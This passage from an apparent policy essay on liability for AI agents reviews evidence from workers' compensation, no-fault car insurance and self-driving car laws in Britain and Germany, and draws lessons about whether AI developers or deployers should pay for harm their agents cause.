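The effect of liability also depends on whether the developer can charge riskier customers more. Hay and Spier study this question for customers who can't pay for the harm they cause. Suppose half of the deployers each cause $2,000 of harm a year and the other half each cause $18,000. A liable developer that can't tell them apart adds the average, $10,000, to everyone's price.

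Now suppose the agent is worth $6,000 a year to a careful deployer and $20,000 to a careless one, before counting harm. The careless deployers stay and the careful ones leave, although each careful one was producing a net benefit of $4,000. If the agent is instead worth $12,000 to careful deployers and $9,000 to careless ones, the careless ones leave and society is better off. Hay and Spier conclude that charging the manufacturer works better than charging only the customers if the harmful customers are more sensitive to price than the others, but may work worse if they are less sensitive.

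Even when customers are all alike, a deployer with too little money to pay for an accident has too little reason to prevent it or to pay for a safer model. In that case, Hay and Spier would hold the deployer liable first and make the developer pay whatever the deployer can't.

These results strengthen the case for making the developer liable when the agent runs on the developer's servers, because training is usually harder to observe than supervision. The case is weaker for an open-weight model, where supervision is hidden from the developer too.

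## Evidence from workplace injuries

American workplace history gives some evidence of how strongly companies respond when the law makes them pay for accidents. Between 1911 and 1921, 43 states adopted workers' compensation, which makes employers pay for workplace injuries whether or not anyone was careless. These laws moved much of the cost of accidents from injured workers to businesses that could spread it through prices, wages and insurance. Only some of those businesses could also prevent accidents cheaply, so their records help show what happens when the best risk spreader isn't the cheapest cost avoider.

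### What employers owed before and after

Before workers' compensation, an injured worker had to prove that the employer was negligent. Even then, the employer owed nothing if it showed that the worker had accepted the ordinary dangers of the job, that a fellow worker had caused the accident, or that the worker had been careless too. A miner hurt by a roof that another miner had propped badly would probably recover nothing. Some states first passed employers' liability laws, which limited these defences but kept negligence as the basis for payment.

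Few cases reached a courtroom, partly because a final decision could take four years and the witnesses often worked for the employer. *Compensation for Accidents before Workers' Compensation* (Fishback and Kantor, 2000) combines several surveys from the early 1900s of families of men who died at work. About 43% received nothing from the employer. The average payment, counting the families that got nothing, was a little over half a year's earnings.

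Workers' compensation made employers pay for workplace injuries regardless of fault. Under New Jersey's 1911 law, whose death benefits many states copied, the employer of a married man with two children who was killed at work paid his family 45% of his wage for up to 300 weeks. For a man on the average wage, those payments were worth about $1,840 at the time of his death, or roughly two and a half years' earnings. Injured workers generally got up to two-thirds of their lost wages and in return gave up the right to sue.

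In *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation* (2000), Fishback and Kantor estimate that payments to accident victims rose by 75% to 200% as a share of wages. One Virginia coal company paid $0.97 per $100 of payroll before the change and $1.70 after it. Among Wisconsin employers, payments rose proportionally more, from about $0.25 to $0.82, though the two surveys covered different mixes of industries.

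Employers therefore had more to gain from preventing accidents, though they still didn't bear the whole loss. But workers now lost less by getting hurt. Whether accidents rose or fell would depend on whose care changed more, as with any accident that two parties can prevent.

### Factories and coal mines

In a 1976 paper, Chelius studied deaths from machinery other than motor vehicles in 26 states between 1900 and 1940. He compared each state's death rate with the national rate to account for nationwide changes, and controlled for each state's safety regulations. He found that both employers' liability laws and workers' compensation reduced deaths.

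This result is rather fragile. Chelius divided deaths by the size of the labour force, but working hours and the use of machinery changed at different speeds in different states. Buffum reanalysed the data in 1992 and controlled for more differences between states, such as how many people worked in large firms. He found the same fall in deaths when he otherwise followed Chelius's method. With other methods the fall was smaller, and he couldn't rule out that workers' compensation had no effect. Buffum also studied a 1906 federal law that limited the defences of interstate railways, and found that it reduced railway accidents.

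In coal mining, by contrast, the death rate was 20% higher under employers' liability laws and 28% higher under workers' compensation. Fishback got these estimates by comparing the 23 leading coal states from 1903 to 1930, controlling for mining regulations, coal prices, cutting machines, strikes and the number of days the mines were open. According to Fishback and Kantor, a 20% increase meant one more death a year for every 965 miners. Buffum built his own sample and got similar results, with increases of 25% and 19%.

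The coal figures are more reliable than the machinery figures in one respect, because government agencies recorded how many hours and days miners worked. Some of the increase might still reflect better reporting of deaths. But deaths were harder for employers to hide than injuries, so better reporting probably doesn't explain all of it.

Fishback and Kantor attribute the difference between the industries to the employer's cost of preventing accidents. A factory owner could put guards over blades and gears, and a foreman could visit sixty workers in about two hours or watch the whole floor from a catwalk. A mine foreman needed a day to reach sixty men, who worked in separate rooms far underground. The roof's condition kept changing, and the miner in the room could watch it much more cheaply than the employer.

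Mines paid by the ton, so the miner also had a reason not to stop and prop the roof. Some miners finished loading a car before setting new props, and the roof fell on them. Under negligence law, a miner hurt this way would probably get little or nothing because he had been careless, but workers' compensation paid him anyway.

An invented example shows how this could raise the death rate even when the employer pays for accidents. Suppose a miner can earn an extra $30 a year by delaying the props, and this raises his yearly chance of a $600 injury by six percentage points. The extra risk costs $36 a year on average. If he bears the full cost, he sets the props on time. If workers' compensation covers half of it, his share is only $18, and he gains $12 by delaying.

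The miner bears $18 of the $36 loss from injuries, and the mine's owner pays the other $18. A supervisor to watch twenty miners would cost the owner $1,000 a year, or $50 per miner, so the owner pays its share of the injuries instead. Together, the miner and the owner lose $36 to gain $30.

Fishback and Kantor argue that the miners weren't worse off, because they had chosen to give up some safety for higher earnings. That is true of the miner in the example because he judged the danger correctly, but real miners may have underestimated how likely they were to be killed by falling rock.

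Mine owners responded to the new laws by setting up first-aid teams and training miners in safety, which lowered their insurance premiums. They could also spread the cost of accidents much better than a miner's widow could. Deaths probably rose anyway because the owners didn't control the precaution that mattered most. This is a serious problem for the view that a business should pay simply because it profits from an activity and can spread the losses.

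### Fewer deaths but more reported injuries

By the 1980s every state had workers' compensation, so economists compared states with higher benefits to states with lower ones. In *Promoting Safety Through Workers' Compensation* (1989), Moore and Viscusi combined a 1982 survey of American households with new federal data on deaths in each occupation, and estimated that fatality rates would be over 20% higher without workers' compensation.

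That figure comes from extending the effect of differences in benefits to a country with no benefits, which is a large step. It also applies to a later economy with much safer jobs, so it doesn't contradict the finding for early coal mines. But it suggests that by the 1980s, across the whole economy, the extra care employers took outweighed any carelessness by workers, at least for fatal accidents.

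Nonfatal injuries show nearly the opposite pattern. Kniesner and Leeth (1991), in *Improving Workplace Safety*, found that a 10% rise in benefits typically went with about 4% more reported injuries, while one study of deaths found a 4% fall. Shapiro (1998), in *Occupational Safety and Health Regulation*, describes Boden's review of sixteen studies, most of which found that injuries rose or stayed the same when benefits increased.

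Workers may have become less careful, which economists call risk-bearing moral hazard. They may also have reported injuries they would once have ignored, which is called claims-reporting moral hazard. Kniesner and Leeth think reporting explains most of the increase. They point out that claims for sprains and back injuries jump on Monday mornings, which suggests that some people claim for injuries they got at the weekend. Shapiro and a colleague doubt that many people would risk severe pain or the loss of a limb for a cheque that covers only part of the cost.

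Newer research supports the view that higher benefits do little to make workers careless. In *Modern US Workers' Compensation and Work-Related Injury*, Huet-Vaughn and Benzarti (2020) studied nine kinds of state reform from recent decades, including some that raised benefits, some that cut them, and some that changed a worker's chance of receiving any. They tracked injuries around the time of each reform and found no evidence that any kind had changed them. They could generally rule out even a moderate effect on both severe and less severe injuries.

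This finding is less encouraging about employers. If more generous benefits raise their costs, they should spend more on safety, and injuries should fall. Employers may have taken a little more care and workers a little less, so that the effects cancelled out. But it seems more likely that changes in benefits were too small, or reached most employers' premiums too slowly, to affect either side much. The early laws, by contrast, had doubled or tripled what employers paid.

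Higher benefits can still raise costs after an injury. Cabral and Dillender (2020), in *The Impact of Benefit Generosity on Workers' Compensation Claims*, found that workers with higher benefits stayed on them longer and had higher medical bills. These changes added 1.4 times as much to costs as the higher benefit rate would have alone.

A liability law for AI agents could create the same reporting problem. If online shops knew someone would pay for their lost records, they would report losses they now put up with. The number of recorded incidents might then rise even if agents were becoming safer. Very large losses, which are hard to hide or invent, would probably be a better guide to whether the law was working.

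### Charging each firm for its own record

Experience rating, which ties a firm's premium to its own accidents, gives large firms a much stronger incentive to prevent injuries than it gives small ones. Kniesner and Leeth give the example of two machine tool makers in Georgia that could each prevent an injury costing $890. The firm with 25 employees would save only $350 in premiums over three years, while the firm with 500 would save more than $1,500. When benefits rose, small firms had the largest increases in injuries and the smallest falls in deaths.

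*Does Experience Rating Help Keep Workers Safe?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) is one of the most detailed recent studies. It comes from California's insurance rating bureau, which has records of individual employers' claims and ratings. The study compared firms that had just become large enough for experience rating with unrated firms of similar size in the same industry. In the first year, claims per dollar of payroll fell 17% more at the newly rated firms, and the effect lasted for all three years studied.

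The researchers also looked at firms whose rating had changed from better than average to worse than average. Such a firm has usually just had an especially bad year and would probably improve anyway, so they measured changes from the year after the period used to set the new rating. By the third year, claims had fallen 8% more at these firms than at other rated firms, and 15% more in construction.

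In *Experience Rating, Incidence of Musculoskeletal Disorders and Related Absences*, Lengagne and Afrite (2015) report similar evidence from France. They used records from 2004 to 2010, when some employers' contributions rose much more than others'. Where muscle and joint disorders were common and contributions rose most, new cases fell substantially, as did the number of days workers missed because of them.

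Other results are less clear. The review *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (2022) found no clear evidence that economic incentives prevent accidents in the studies it covered, although an earlier review had found moderate evidence that experience rating reduces injuries. In the Netherlands, employers pay more if their workers go on to disability benefits. *Do Stronger Employer Responsibilities Enhance Work Accommodation for Sick-Listed Workers?* (2025) cites a study which found that removing this charge for small firms in 2003 caused more workers to go on to benefits, but restoring it in 2008 had no effect. By then employers also had to cover two years of sick pay, which may have been enough of an incentive.

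A more basic problem with the Californian figures is that they count claims, not injuries. A firm can improve its record by preventing accidents or by stopping injured workers from claiming. Roberts, Burton and Bodah (2005), in *Workplace Injuries and Diseases*, describe a survey of Quebec employers which found that experience rating led them both to improve safety and to fight claims.

In British Columbia, the Institute for Work & Health (2021) surveyed 699 people with a work-related injury or illness in the previous three years. It estimated that employers had tried to discourage a claim in 3.7% to 13% of cases, and thought the lower end more likely. Among workers who said their employer had done this, 41% said it offered staff a bonus for avoiding accidents, compared with 6% of other workers. Such a bonus gives colleagues a reason to discourage claims too.

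Even the lower estimate could matter a lot for a study that counts claims. Of the about 404 people in the survey who had missed at least two days of work, only about 187 claimed. Another 26 didn't claim because they expected trouble or felt pressure from their employer. If all 26 had claimed, there would have been about 213 claims, so the pressure may have reduced claims by about 12%. If experience rating alone caused pressure on that scale, it could explain most of a 17% fall in claims without any improvement in safety.

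That is close to a worst case, because some of the 26 might not have claimed anyway and employers have other reasons to discourage claims. But it means the Californian study can't show how much of the fall was real. The researchers also work for an organisation of insurers that runs the rating system, so they had some interest in finding that the system works.

Premiums based on reported incidents might reward businesses that run AI agents for concealing harm as well as for taking care. A business couldn't threaten an outside victim with dismissal, but it could record less of what its agents do, or be slow to tell a victim whose agent was responsible. Premiums might also adjust too late. California bases a firm's workers' compensation rating on claims from two to four years earlier, and by then a business may have replaced its AI model several times.

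### Who paid in the end

Employers made the payments for workers' compensation, but workers often bore much of the cost through lower wages. In 1911, an employer in Washington state warned that competition with neighbouring states would force firms to take the cost out of their workers' pay.

To test the idea, Fishback and Kantor compared wages across states and years in three dangerous industries. They estimated how much wages fell when expected accident benefits rose, allowing for changes in prices, skills and working hours. An extra $1 of expected benefits probably cost an employer about $1.67 in premiums, because premiums also covered insurers' expenses. The ranges below come from two versions of the model.

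| Workers | Fall in wages for each extra $1 of expected benefits | Share of the employer's insurance cost recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Coal miners | $1.72 to $2.50 | 103% to 150% |
| Lumber workers | $0.69 to $1.04 | 41% to 62% |
| Unionised building workers | None | None |

The coal figures are suspiciously high, since there is no obvious reason for wages to fall by more than the insurance cost. Still, coal employers seem to have passed on most or all of the cost to miners, while building workers' unions prevented any wage cut. Unions may have protected miners too. In one version of the model, an extra $1 of benefits reduced wages by $2.68 where no miners belonged to the union and by $0.44 where all of them did, but the other version shows no clear difference.

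Later studies also find large effects on wages. Fishback and Kantor cite an estimate that workers in the 1970s and 1980s paid for 56% to 86% of their employers' workers' compensation costs through lower wages. Moore and Viscusi attribute about a tenth of the fall in wages to safer workplaces, because people accept lower pay for a less dangerous job, and the rest directly to better benefits.

Passing the cost on through lower wages, like passing it on through higher prices, doesn't necessarily remove the employer's reason to prevent accidents. If every mine in a district pays $10,000 a year more for accidents and cuts its wage bill by as much, a mine that then halves its accidents still saves $5,000 a year. It would lose that saving only if its workers noticed that they could now expect less in benefits and demanded higher pay to make up for it.

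Workers may have gained even where they paid for the whole scheme, because most had found it hard to buy accident insurance on their own. Insurers couldn't tell careful workers from careless ones, so they charged a lot and limited the cover. In 1919 Aetna offered doctors up to $10,000 of accidental-death cover, but offered some coal miners only $250. In a federal survey of 7,475 working-class households from 1917 to 1919, only 10% had accident insurance.

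The same survey shows that families had been saving money in case of an accident. When expected benefits were $7.15 a year higher, households saved $8 to $12 less a year, with other differences held constant. Fishback and Kantor show that this is what we would expect if workers couldn't buy as much insurance as they wanted. The finding supports the risk spreader rule where victims can't easily insure themselves, and counts against Priest's argument that liability mostly replaces cheaper cover. A small shop that can't insure its records against damage by strangers' AI agents would be in a similar position.

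But the developer doesn't pay the shop wages that it could cut, so if it had to pay for the shop's losses, it would try to pass the cost on through its fees instead. The wage evidence suggests that bargaining power would affect how much of the cost it could pass on. A large deployer might refuse a fee increase, as the building unions refused wage cuts, while small businesses would probably have to accept it.

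### How far an AI agent is like a coal mine

These studies concern people hurt doing their own jobs, so any lesson for AI agents is an inference. The deployer seems most like the miner. A marketing firm that removes the approval steps from its agent finishes its work sooner, much as the miner earned more by leaving the props until later. If the developer pays for all harm to outsiders, the firm keeps the gain from working faster while the developer pays for the extra accidents. Like the mine's owner, the developer may find it cheaper to pay for those accidents than to watch every customer.

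The deployer may be even less careful than the miner was. A miner covered by workers' compensation still lost at least a third of his wages when he was hurt, felt all of the pain and might die, yet the coal studies suggest that he took more risks. When the marketing firm's agent wipes an online shop's records, the firm may lose nothing. Even if it had to pay a third of the shop's losses, it would have less reason to be careful than the miner had. So a small fixed contribution from the deployer probably wouldn't be enough, at least for precautions that protect only strangers.

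Unlike the miner, the online shop doesn't earn more when the agent works faster, and it never agreed to take a risk in return for higher pay. Fishback and Kantor's argument that miners had chosen their extra danger therefore doesn't apply to the shop. Lawmakers limited injured workers' benefits partly to keep workers careful, but that reason is much weaker for the shop, which needs passwords and backups anyway.

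Whether the developer is more like the factory owner or the mine owner depends on how customers run the agent. Better training works without anyone's attention, like a guard over a blade. If the agents run on the developer's servers, software can check thousands of them more easily than a foreman can watch workers from a catwalk. That makes the developer more like the factory owner, and Chelius's results give limited support for expecting liability to reduce accidents in that case.

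If customers run an open-weight model on their own computers, only they, as deployers, can watch the agent. The coal evidence suggests that making the developer pay for all the harm would then be a mistake, because the deployers would profit from not watching.

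## Evidence from no-fault and compulsory insurance for drivers

Careless drivers often hurt strangers, as AI agents can, whereas workers' compensation covers people hurt doing their own jobs. In the 1970s many American states changed who pays for injuries on the road, and some later changed back. Economists have used these changes to study whether people drive less carefully when someone else pays for the harm.

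### Two kinds of insurance law

Under ordinary negligence law, a careless driver owes money to anyone they injure, and the driver's liability insurance usually pays it. Writers on car insurance call this the tort system. Under no-fault insurance, each injured person's own insurer pays their medical bills and lost wages, no matter who caused the crash, and the law limits the injured person's right to sue the other driver.

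Suppose reading messages at the wheel adds one in a thousand to a driver's yearly chance of injuring someone else, and such an injury costs $50,000. The expected harm to others is $50 a year. Under the tort system, the driver's insurer pays and has a reason to charge such drivers more. Under no-fault, the injured person's insurer pays and spreads the cost over all its customers. So no-fault laws are a test of what happens when a society spreads losses widely and makes individuals less liable for them.

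The test is only partial in the United States. No-fault states let victims sue once an injury passes a threshold, which may be an amount of medical bills or a type of injury, such as permanent disfigurement. Even so, Hammitt and Rolph (1985), in *Limiting Liability for Automobile Accidents*, found that modest thresholds halved the number of successful claimants, and that the strictest might exclude nine-tenths of potential claimants. The tort system generally still covers damage to vehicles. Other states, called add-on states, require or offer no-fault benefits without restricting lawsuits.

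Compulsory insurance differs from no-fault because it requires drivers to carry insurance but, in a tort state, the careless driver's insurer still pays the victim. Massachusetts introduced it in 1927, and 45 states had it by 1997. It could make drivers more careful or less. An uninsured driver with no savings has little to lose from a lawsuit, so a premium that rises after a crash may make that driver more careful. But an uninsured driver who owns a house may become less careful once an insurer covers the loss.

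### What compulsory insurance did to road deaths

States that adopted no-fault also made insurance compulsory, usually at the same time, so early studies measured the two policies together. In *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, Cohen and Dehejia (2003) tried to separate their effects using records from all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998. They controlled for lasting differences between states, nationwide changes from year to year, and factors such as unemployment, income and the share of young people.

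To study compulsory insurance, they left out every state and year with a no-fault or add-on law. They found that making insurance compulsory cut the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from a base of 12.9%.

Cohen and Dehejia also tested whether being insured makes people drive worse. Comparing the share of uninsured drivers with the number of deaths can't settle this, because people may be more likely to buy insurance where roads are dangerous. So they used the compulsory insurance laws as an instrumental variable, meaning something that changes how many people have insurance but should affect deaths only through that change. They estimated that each percentage-point fall in the share of drivers without insurance raised deaths by about 2%.

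This result is weaker than it looks. The method in effect divides a law's effect on deaths by its effect on the share of drivers who are uninsured. If the laws cut that share by 2.4 percentage points and each point added 2% to deaths, deaths should have risen by about 5% where insurance became compulsory. But when Cohen and Dehejia measured the laws' effect on deaths directly, they found no clear change. They suggest that people who stayed uninsured drove more carefully to avoid getting caught, but that would have affected both estimates. The difference in samples is a likelier explanation. The direct estimate uses 803 yearly state records, while the other uses only 489 because the figures on uninsured drivers begin in 1976. We shouldn't put much weight on an effect that depends on which years are in the sample.

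Raising the amount of insurance that drivers must buy may also have made them less careful. Ten states raised their minimum between 1982 and 2006, and road deaths per person fell less there than in other states. After adjusting for income, alcohol consumption, weather and traffic laws, a 10% higher minimum was associated with about 1% more deaths. But only about a fifth of American drivers buy just the minimum. If they were responsible for the whole increase, and had been causing about a fifth of deaths, the number of deaths they caused would have had to rise by about 5%. That seems like a large effect for a few thousand dollars of extra cover, so part of the increase probably has another cause.

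### Did no-fault raise deaths by 6% or 10%?

To isolate the effect of no-fault, Cohen and Dehejia compared no-fault states with tort states that had compulsory insurance, again leaving out the add-on states. They report that no-fault raised road deaths by about 6%, or 2,400 to 3,200 a year. A summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, which published the paper, puts the increase higher, at about 10%, or 5,160 to 6,450 deaths (*Auto Insurance and Traffic Fatalities*, 2003).

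The larger number fits the paper's statistics better. Its main estimate is that no-fault adds 25.8 deaths a year per million people. Multiplying this by 200 million people gives 5,160 deaths, and multiplying it by 250 million gives 6,450, which is exactly the range in the summary. The average state in the study had about 4.7 million people and roughly 1,000 road deaths a year, or about 210 per million, so an extra 25.8 would be an increase of about 12%. The smaller range is 6% of 40,000 to 53,000 deaths, but the paper doesn't show the calculation behind the 6%.

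Both ranges are also calculated as if every state had no-fault, although less than half of Americans lived in no-fault states. The number of extra deaths it caused would therefore be much lower.

The estimate is also quite uncertain. Its standard error implies a range of roughly 12 to 40 extra deaths per million people, or about 6% to 19%. When Cohen and Dehejia used only a four-year window around each change in the law, the increase shrank to 7.6 per million, or about 4%, and they couldn't distinguish it from zero. But they found more deaths where the thresholds for suing were higher. We would expect this if liability makes drivers careful, because a higher threshold protects careless drivers from more lawsuits.

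### Why other studies disagree

The economist Elisabeth Landes reported in 1982 that no-fault increased road deaths, especially in states with high thresholds. Paul Zador and Adrian Lund objected that she had ignored changes in drinking ages, speed limits and motorcycle helmet laws. When they repeated her analysis with more years of data, they found the opposite effect.

*Assessment of the Effect of No-Fault Insurance on Fatal and Injury Accident Rates* (Gallo, 1984), a report for the US Department of Transportation, used a simpler method. It compared the change in fatal accidents per mile after 16 states adopted no-fault with the change over the same years in the other 34. *The Effect of No-Fault Automobile Insurance on Driver Behavior and Automobile Accidents* (Loughran, 2001), a report for the research organisation RAND, studied 16 states that adopted no-fault between 1971 and 1976. *The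 Incentive Effects of No-Fault Automobile Insurance* (Cummins, Phillips and Weiss, 2001) covered every state over a much longer period and allowed for the possibility that states with many accidents were more likely to adopt no-fault.

Ghazal (2008), in *Three Essays on Insurance*, reviews most of the American studies (though not Gallo's) and several foreign ones, including Ian McEwin's on New Zealand and Rose Anne Devlin's on Quebec. Ghazal adds a new study of seven Canadian provinces.

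| Study | Place and period | Estimated effect of no-fault on road deaths or fatal accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Gallo | United States, 1967–1981 | No clear change |
| Loughran | United States, 1971–1976 | No clear change |
| Cummins and colleagues | United States, 1968–1994 | 7% to 14% more |
| Cohen and Dehejia | United States, 1970–1998 | 6% more in the text, about 12% by the statistics |
| McEwin | New Zealand and Australia, 1970–1981 | 16% more |
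| Devlin | Quebec and Ontario, 1966–1984 | 9.6% more |
| Ghazal | Seven Canadian provinces, about 30 years | About 5% more |

In the United States, studies that look only at the years around a change in the law find little effect on deaths, while those covering decades find more deaths under no-fault. Cohen and Dehejia's results show the same pattern. Drivers and insurers may take years to adjust to a new law, in which case the longer studies are closer to the truth. But over decades, no-fault and tort states may also have come to differ in ways that the researchers didn't measure. Gallo's test couldn't reliably detect a change smaller than about 7%, so a 6% increase could have gone undetected, but a 12% increase is less likely to have been missed.

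The larger estimates depend heavily on adjustments for other differences between states. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's research magazine, describes an earlier version of the work by Cummins and colleagues, covering 1982 to 1994. Fatal accident rates were about 15% lower in no-fault states than in tort states, but tort states also had more speeding and drinking, more driving on rural highways and worse emergency services. After adjusting for such differences, the researchers concluded that no-fault raised the death rate by 5.5% to 9.9%. That estimate could easily be wrong if they missed another important difference between the two groups.

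Some of the disagreement is about what counts as no-fault. According to Ghazal, the estimate by Cummins and colleagues is 13–14% when they treat all no-fault laws alike, but about 7% when they use the share of claims that each law keeps out of court. A study by Frank Sloan and colleagues found that barring a quarter of claims raised the death rate of drivers over 21 by 18%. That seems too high, because typical no-fault laws barred about 70% of victims from suing. If the effect grew in proportion, deaths would have risen by about half, and nobody has found a rise close to that.

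Canada offers a better comparison because its no-fault laws vary more in how much they restrict lawsuits. Quebec and Manitoba don't allow lawsuits over even serious injuries, and Ghazal estimates that no-fault increased fatal accidents there by about 6.3%. In Saskatchewan, where victims could sue above a monetary threshold, the increase was about 4.1%. In Ontario, where victims could sue if their injuries fit a description of serious injury, Ghazal found no clear effect. This ordering gives some support to the idea that liability makes drivers more careful, although the first two estimates are close.

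No-fault laws also differ in how much drivers pay after causing a crash. If causing a crash sharply raises a driver's premium, the driver has a reason to be careful even if the victim can't sue. When Quebec began to charge drivers according to their driving records, collisions and traffic violations fell. Cummins and colleagues recommend keeping no-fault but charging drivers with poor records much more, which might preserve its quicker payments without making the roads more dangerous. For AI agents, this would mean that a firm's costs depended on the accidents its agents caused, even if victims claimed from their own insurers.

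Most of these studies count deaths because the records are good. But families in American no-fault states can generally still sue over a death, so the laws mostly remove liability for lesser injuries. Deaths might still rise, because a driver who worries less about minor crashes will probably have serious ones more often too. The effect on lesser injuries could be larger but is hard to measure. In Quebec, Devlin found that accidents causing injury rose by about 27%, compared with 9.6% for fatal accidents. Some of that gap may come from reporting, since people have more reason to report an injury when an insurer is certain to pay.

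Together, the studies suggest that no-fault raised road deaths by several percent, but we can't rule out an effect close to zero in the United States.

### What happened when states gave up no-fault

The best evidence from repeals of no-fault concerns insurance costs rather than safety. *How Does Tort Law Affect Consumer Auto Insurance Costs?* (2015) found that households spent 12% less on car insurance after their state repealed no-fault. RAND's *The U.S. Experience with No-Fault Automobile Insurance* attributes the growing cost of no-fault mainly to a steep rise in medical costs.

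That complicates Priest's argument that victims can insure themselves much more cheaply than liability can protect them. No-fault did avoid some legal expense. In simulations that Ghazal reviews, it reduced the cost of handling claims and paid victims about two months sooner. But insurers lost more than they saved if they then paid much higher medical bills. An online shop's insurer might have the same problem if it had to pay whatever a data recovery firm charged.

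Colorado returned to the tort system in 2003. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Auto Injuries?* (Heaton and Helland, 2019) found that the characteristics of car injuries hardly changed around that time. If liability had made drivers much more careful, we might expect fewer of the worst injuries. But the study examined how doctors treated patients, not how often people crashed, so it is only weak evidence that the change had little effect on driving.

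### Making employers and car owners pay

Employers generally have to compensate people whom their employees carelessly injure while driving for work. That gives a delivery company a reason to train its drivers, track their speed and set schedules they can meet safely. If only the driver were liable, a company could set impossible schedules and leave a driver with few savings to face the lawsuits. A business that deploys an AI agent is in a similar position because it gives the agent its work and can monitor what it does.

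Car owners have less control. Someone who lends a car usually owes nothing for the borrower's driving unless lending it was careless. But New York and some other states make the owner pay when someone driving with the owner's permission carelessly injures another person. Rental companies had to pay under these laws until 2005, when the federal Graves Amendment exempted businesses that rent or lease vehicles. They can still be liable for their own negligence, such as renting out a car with bad brakes.

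A rental company can spread risk better than its customer, but the customer decides how fast to drive. The Graves Amendment therefore removed a liability based largely on the company's ability to pay, and kept its liability for failing to take precautions within its control. The same approach to AI agents would make a developer pay for careless training but not for a deployer's decision to give an agent too much access.

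A rental company now has less reason, however, to take precautions that courts don't require. Fitting speed limiters or charging reckless customers more might prevent crashes, but would save the company little in damages. Because only some states had made rental companies pay, researchers could compare rental-car crashes in those states with crashes elsewhere, before and after 2005. Without such a comparison, we can't tell whether the Graves Amendment made the roads more dangerous.

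### How far drivers resemble AI companies

Drivers have a strong reason to be careful whatever the liability rule, because they can die in their own crashes. Suppose reading messages at the wheel adds a one-in-100,000 chance each year of killing the driver. If the driver values their life at $10 million, that risk costs them $100 a year. In the earlier example, the same habit also does $50 of expected harm to others. A driver liable for all of that harm would face a total cost of $150, and removing liability would reduce it by only a third.

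Unlike a driver, a developer doesn't risk injury when its agent causes an accident, such as wiping a stranger's records. If the law doesn't make it pay, its main reasons to prevent the accident are to protect its reputation and keep its customers. Removing liability could therefore weaken its incentive by much more than a third. Even under the tort system, most drivers had liability insurance, so they paid for crashes mainly through their premiums. A company without full insurance would have to pay some of the damages directly.

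This suggests that the driver studies may understate how strongly liability would affect AI companies, though none of those studies looked at companies. The inference would be wrong for a developer whose customers left after any serious accident, because losing them would punish it about as reliably as a court would. But customers may never hear about the accident, or may not care about one that harmed only strangers.

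The studies also measure how carefully people act from day to day, which is more like a deployer supervising its agent than a developer looking for better training methods. So they are most relevant to what would happen if deployers stopped paying for their agents' accidents. An increase of several percent in road deaths is modest, but drivers still have their own fear of injury to keep them careful. A deployer doesn't, so it might cut back on supervision much more than drivers cut back on care.

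No-fault may still suit drivers because, as Geistfeld noted, they expose each other to similar risks. When Saskatchewan let drivers choose in 2003, fewer than 1% switched from no-fault to the liability system, though many may have stayed only because no-fault was the default. An online shop that runs no agents doesn't expose others to the risks that agents pose to it, so it lacks the drivers' reason to give up its right to sue.

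## Who pays when a car drives itself

The drivers in the no-fault studies controlled their own cars. As software takes over the driving, the ability to prevent a crash shifts from the person in the seat to the company behind the software. Lawmakers and courts have already had to decide who pays as this happens, so self-driving cars are a useful comparison for AI agents.

### Britain's insurer-first rule

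In Britain, someone hit by a car usually has to show that the driver was careless, which is hard if nobody was driving. Parliament dealt with this in the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*. The Act's liability rules have applied everywhere in the UK except Northern Ireland since April 2021, according to the legal scholar James Goudkamp.

Suppose a car that is driving itself hits a cyclist. The claim goes through three steps:

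1. The cyclist claims from the car's insurer. The cyclist has to show that the car caused the accident while driving itself, but not that anyone was careless or that the software was faulty.
2. The insurer pays for the injuries and, up to a limit, for damage to the cyclist's property. It pays less if the cyclist was partly to blame.
3. The insurer can then recover the money from anyone else who would have been liable to the cyclist, such as a manufacturer that sold a defective car.

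The cyclist still gets paid, but if the policy allows it, the insurer can also recover money from an owner who made forbidden changes to the software or ignored an update they should have known was critical for safety. A similar rule for AI agents could make a deployer pay if it switched off approval steps or kept using an old model after the developer released a safer one.

This arrangement makes a good risk spreader pay first and gives it a reason to look for whoever could have prevented the accident. Calabresi and Hirschoff suggested something similar for products that injure outsiders.

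But the manufacturer has less reason to improve its software if insurers rarely try to recover their payouts from it. Suppose a typical claim is £20,000 and proving a fault in the software costs £200,000. No insurer would sue over one crash, though an insurer with fifty similar claims involving the same model might. Insurers could also charge more to cover a model that crashes often, which would make it harder to sell.

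Insurers will also need time-stamped data showing whether the self-driving system was on, according to a government statement to the UK Parliament, *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025). The UK government's *Call for Evidence Developing AV Regulatory Framework* considers requiring companies to keep this data for 39 months. That covers the three years people normally have to sue over an injury, plus three months to retrieve the data. Victims of AI agents would need similar protection, because a company could otherwise delete its logs before anyone asked for them.

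### A company that answers for the driving

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires every self-driving car that the government authorises to have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company responsible for making sure that the car continues to drive itself safely and legally. The government must set requirements meant to ensure that this company is reputable, competent and financially sound, and must aim for the cars to drive at least as safely as careful and competent human drivers.

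While the car drives itself, the person in the driving seat generally commits no offence if it speeds or runs a red light. The car may signal that person to take over, but it must give them enough time to prepare and deal safely with the situation if they don't respond. These rules avoid the problem Segal described, in which the law holds the person nearest the accident responsible for failing to supervise a system they don't really control.

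A regulator can fine the company or withdraw its authorisation. Compensation for the cyclist still depends on the 2018 Act. The regulator can act when a car runs a red light without hitting anyone, so the company has a reason to fix the problem before a crash. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa preferred fines to liability for the same reason.

There are no accident figures to show whether the full scheme works. The UK government can't authorise any cars until Parliament approves a set of safety principles, and it was still consulting on a draft when it published *Automated vehicles* (2026). The law firm CMS expects full implementation in the second half of 2027 (*UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*).

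### Germany and the United States

Germany had less need for a new rule. Under its Road Traffic Act, the keeper of a car, usually its owner, pays for harm caused by its operation even if nobody was careless. Compulsory insurance covers this liability, and the victim's claim stays the same when software takes over. But when an automated system causes the harm, lawmakers doubled the limit on the keeper's liability for deaths and injuries from €5 million to €10 million per accident.

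A keeper can maintain the car and decide how much to use it, but can't improve the software. As in Britain, the manufacturer's incentive to improve it depends partly on whether insurers try to recover their payouts from the manufacturer. The equivalent rule for AI agents would make the deployer strictly liable and let its insurer pursue the developer.

In the United States, crash victims usually have to show that a driver was careless or that a product was defective. As drivers do less, more victims have to bring their claims against manufacturers.

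| Country | Who normally pays the victim first | What the victim must show |
|---|---|---|
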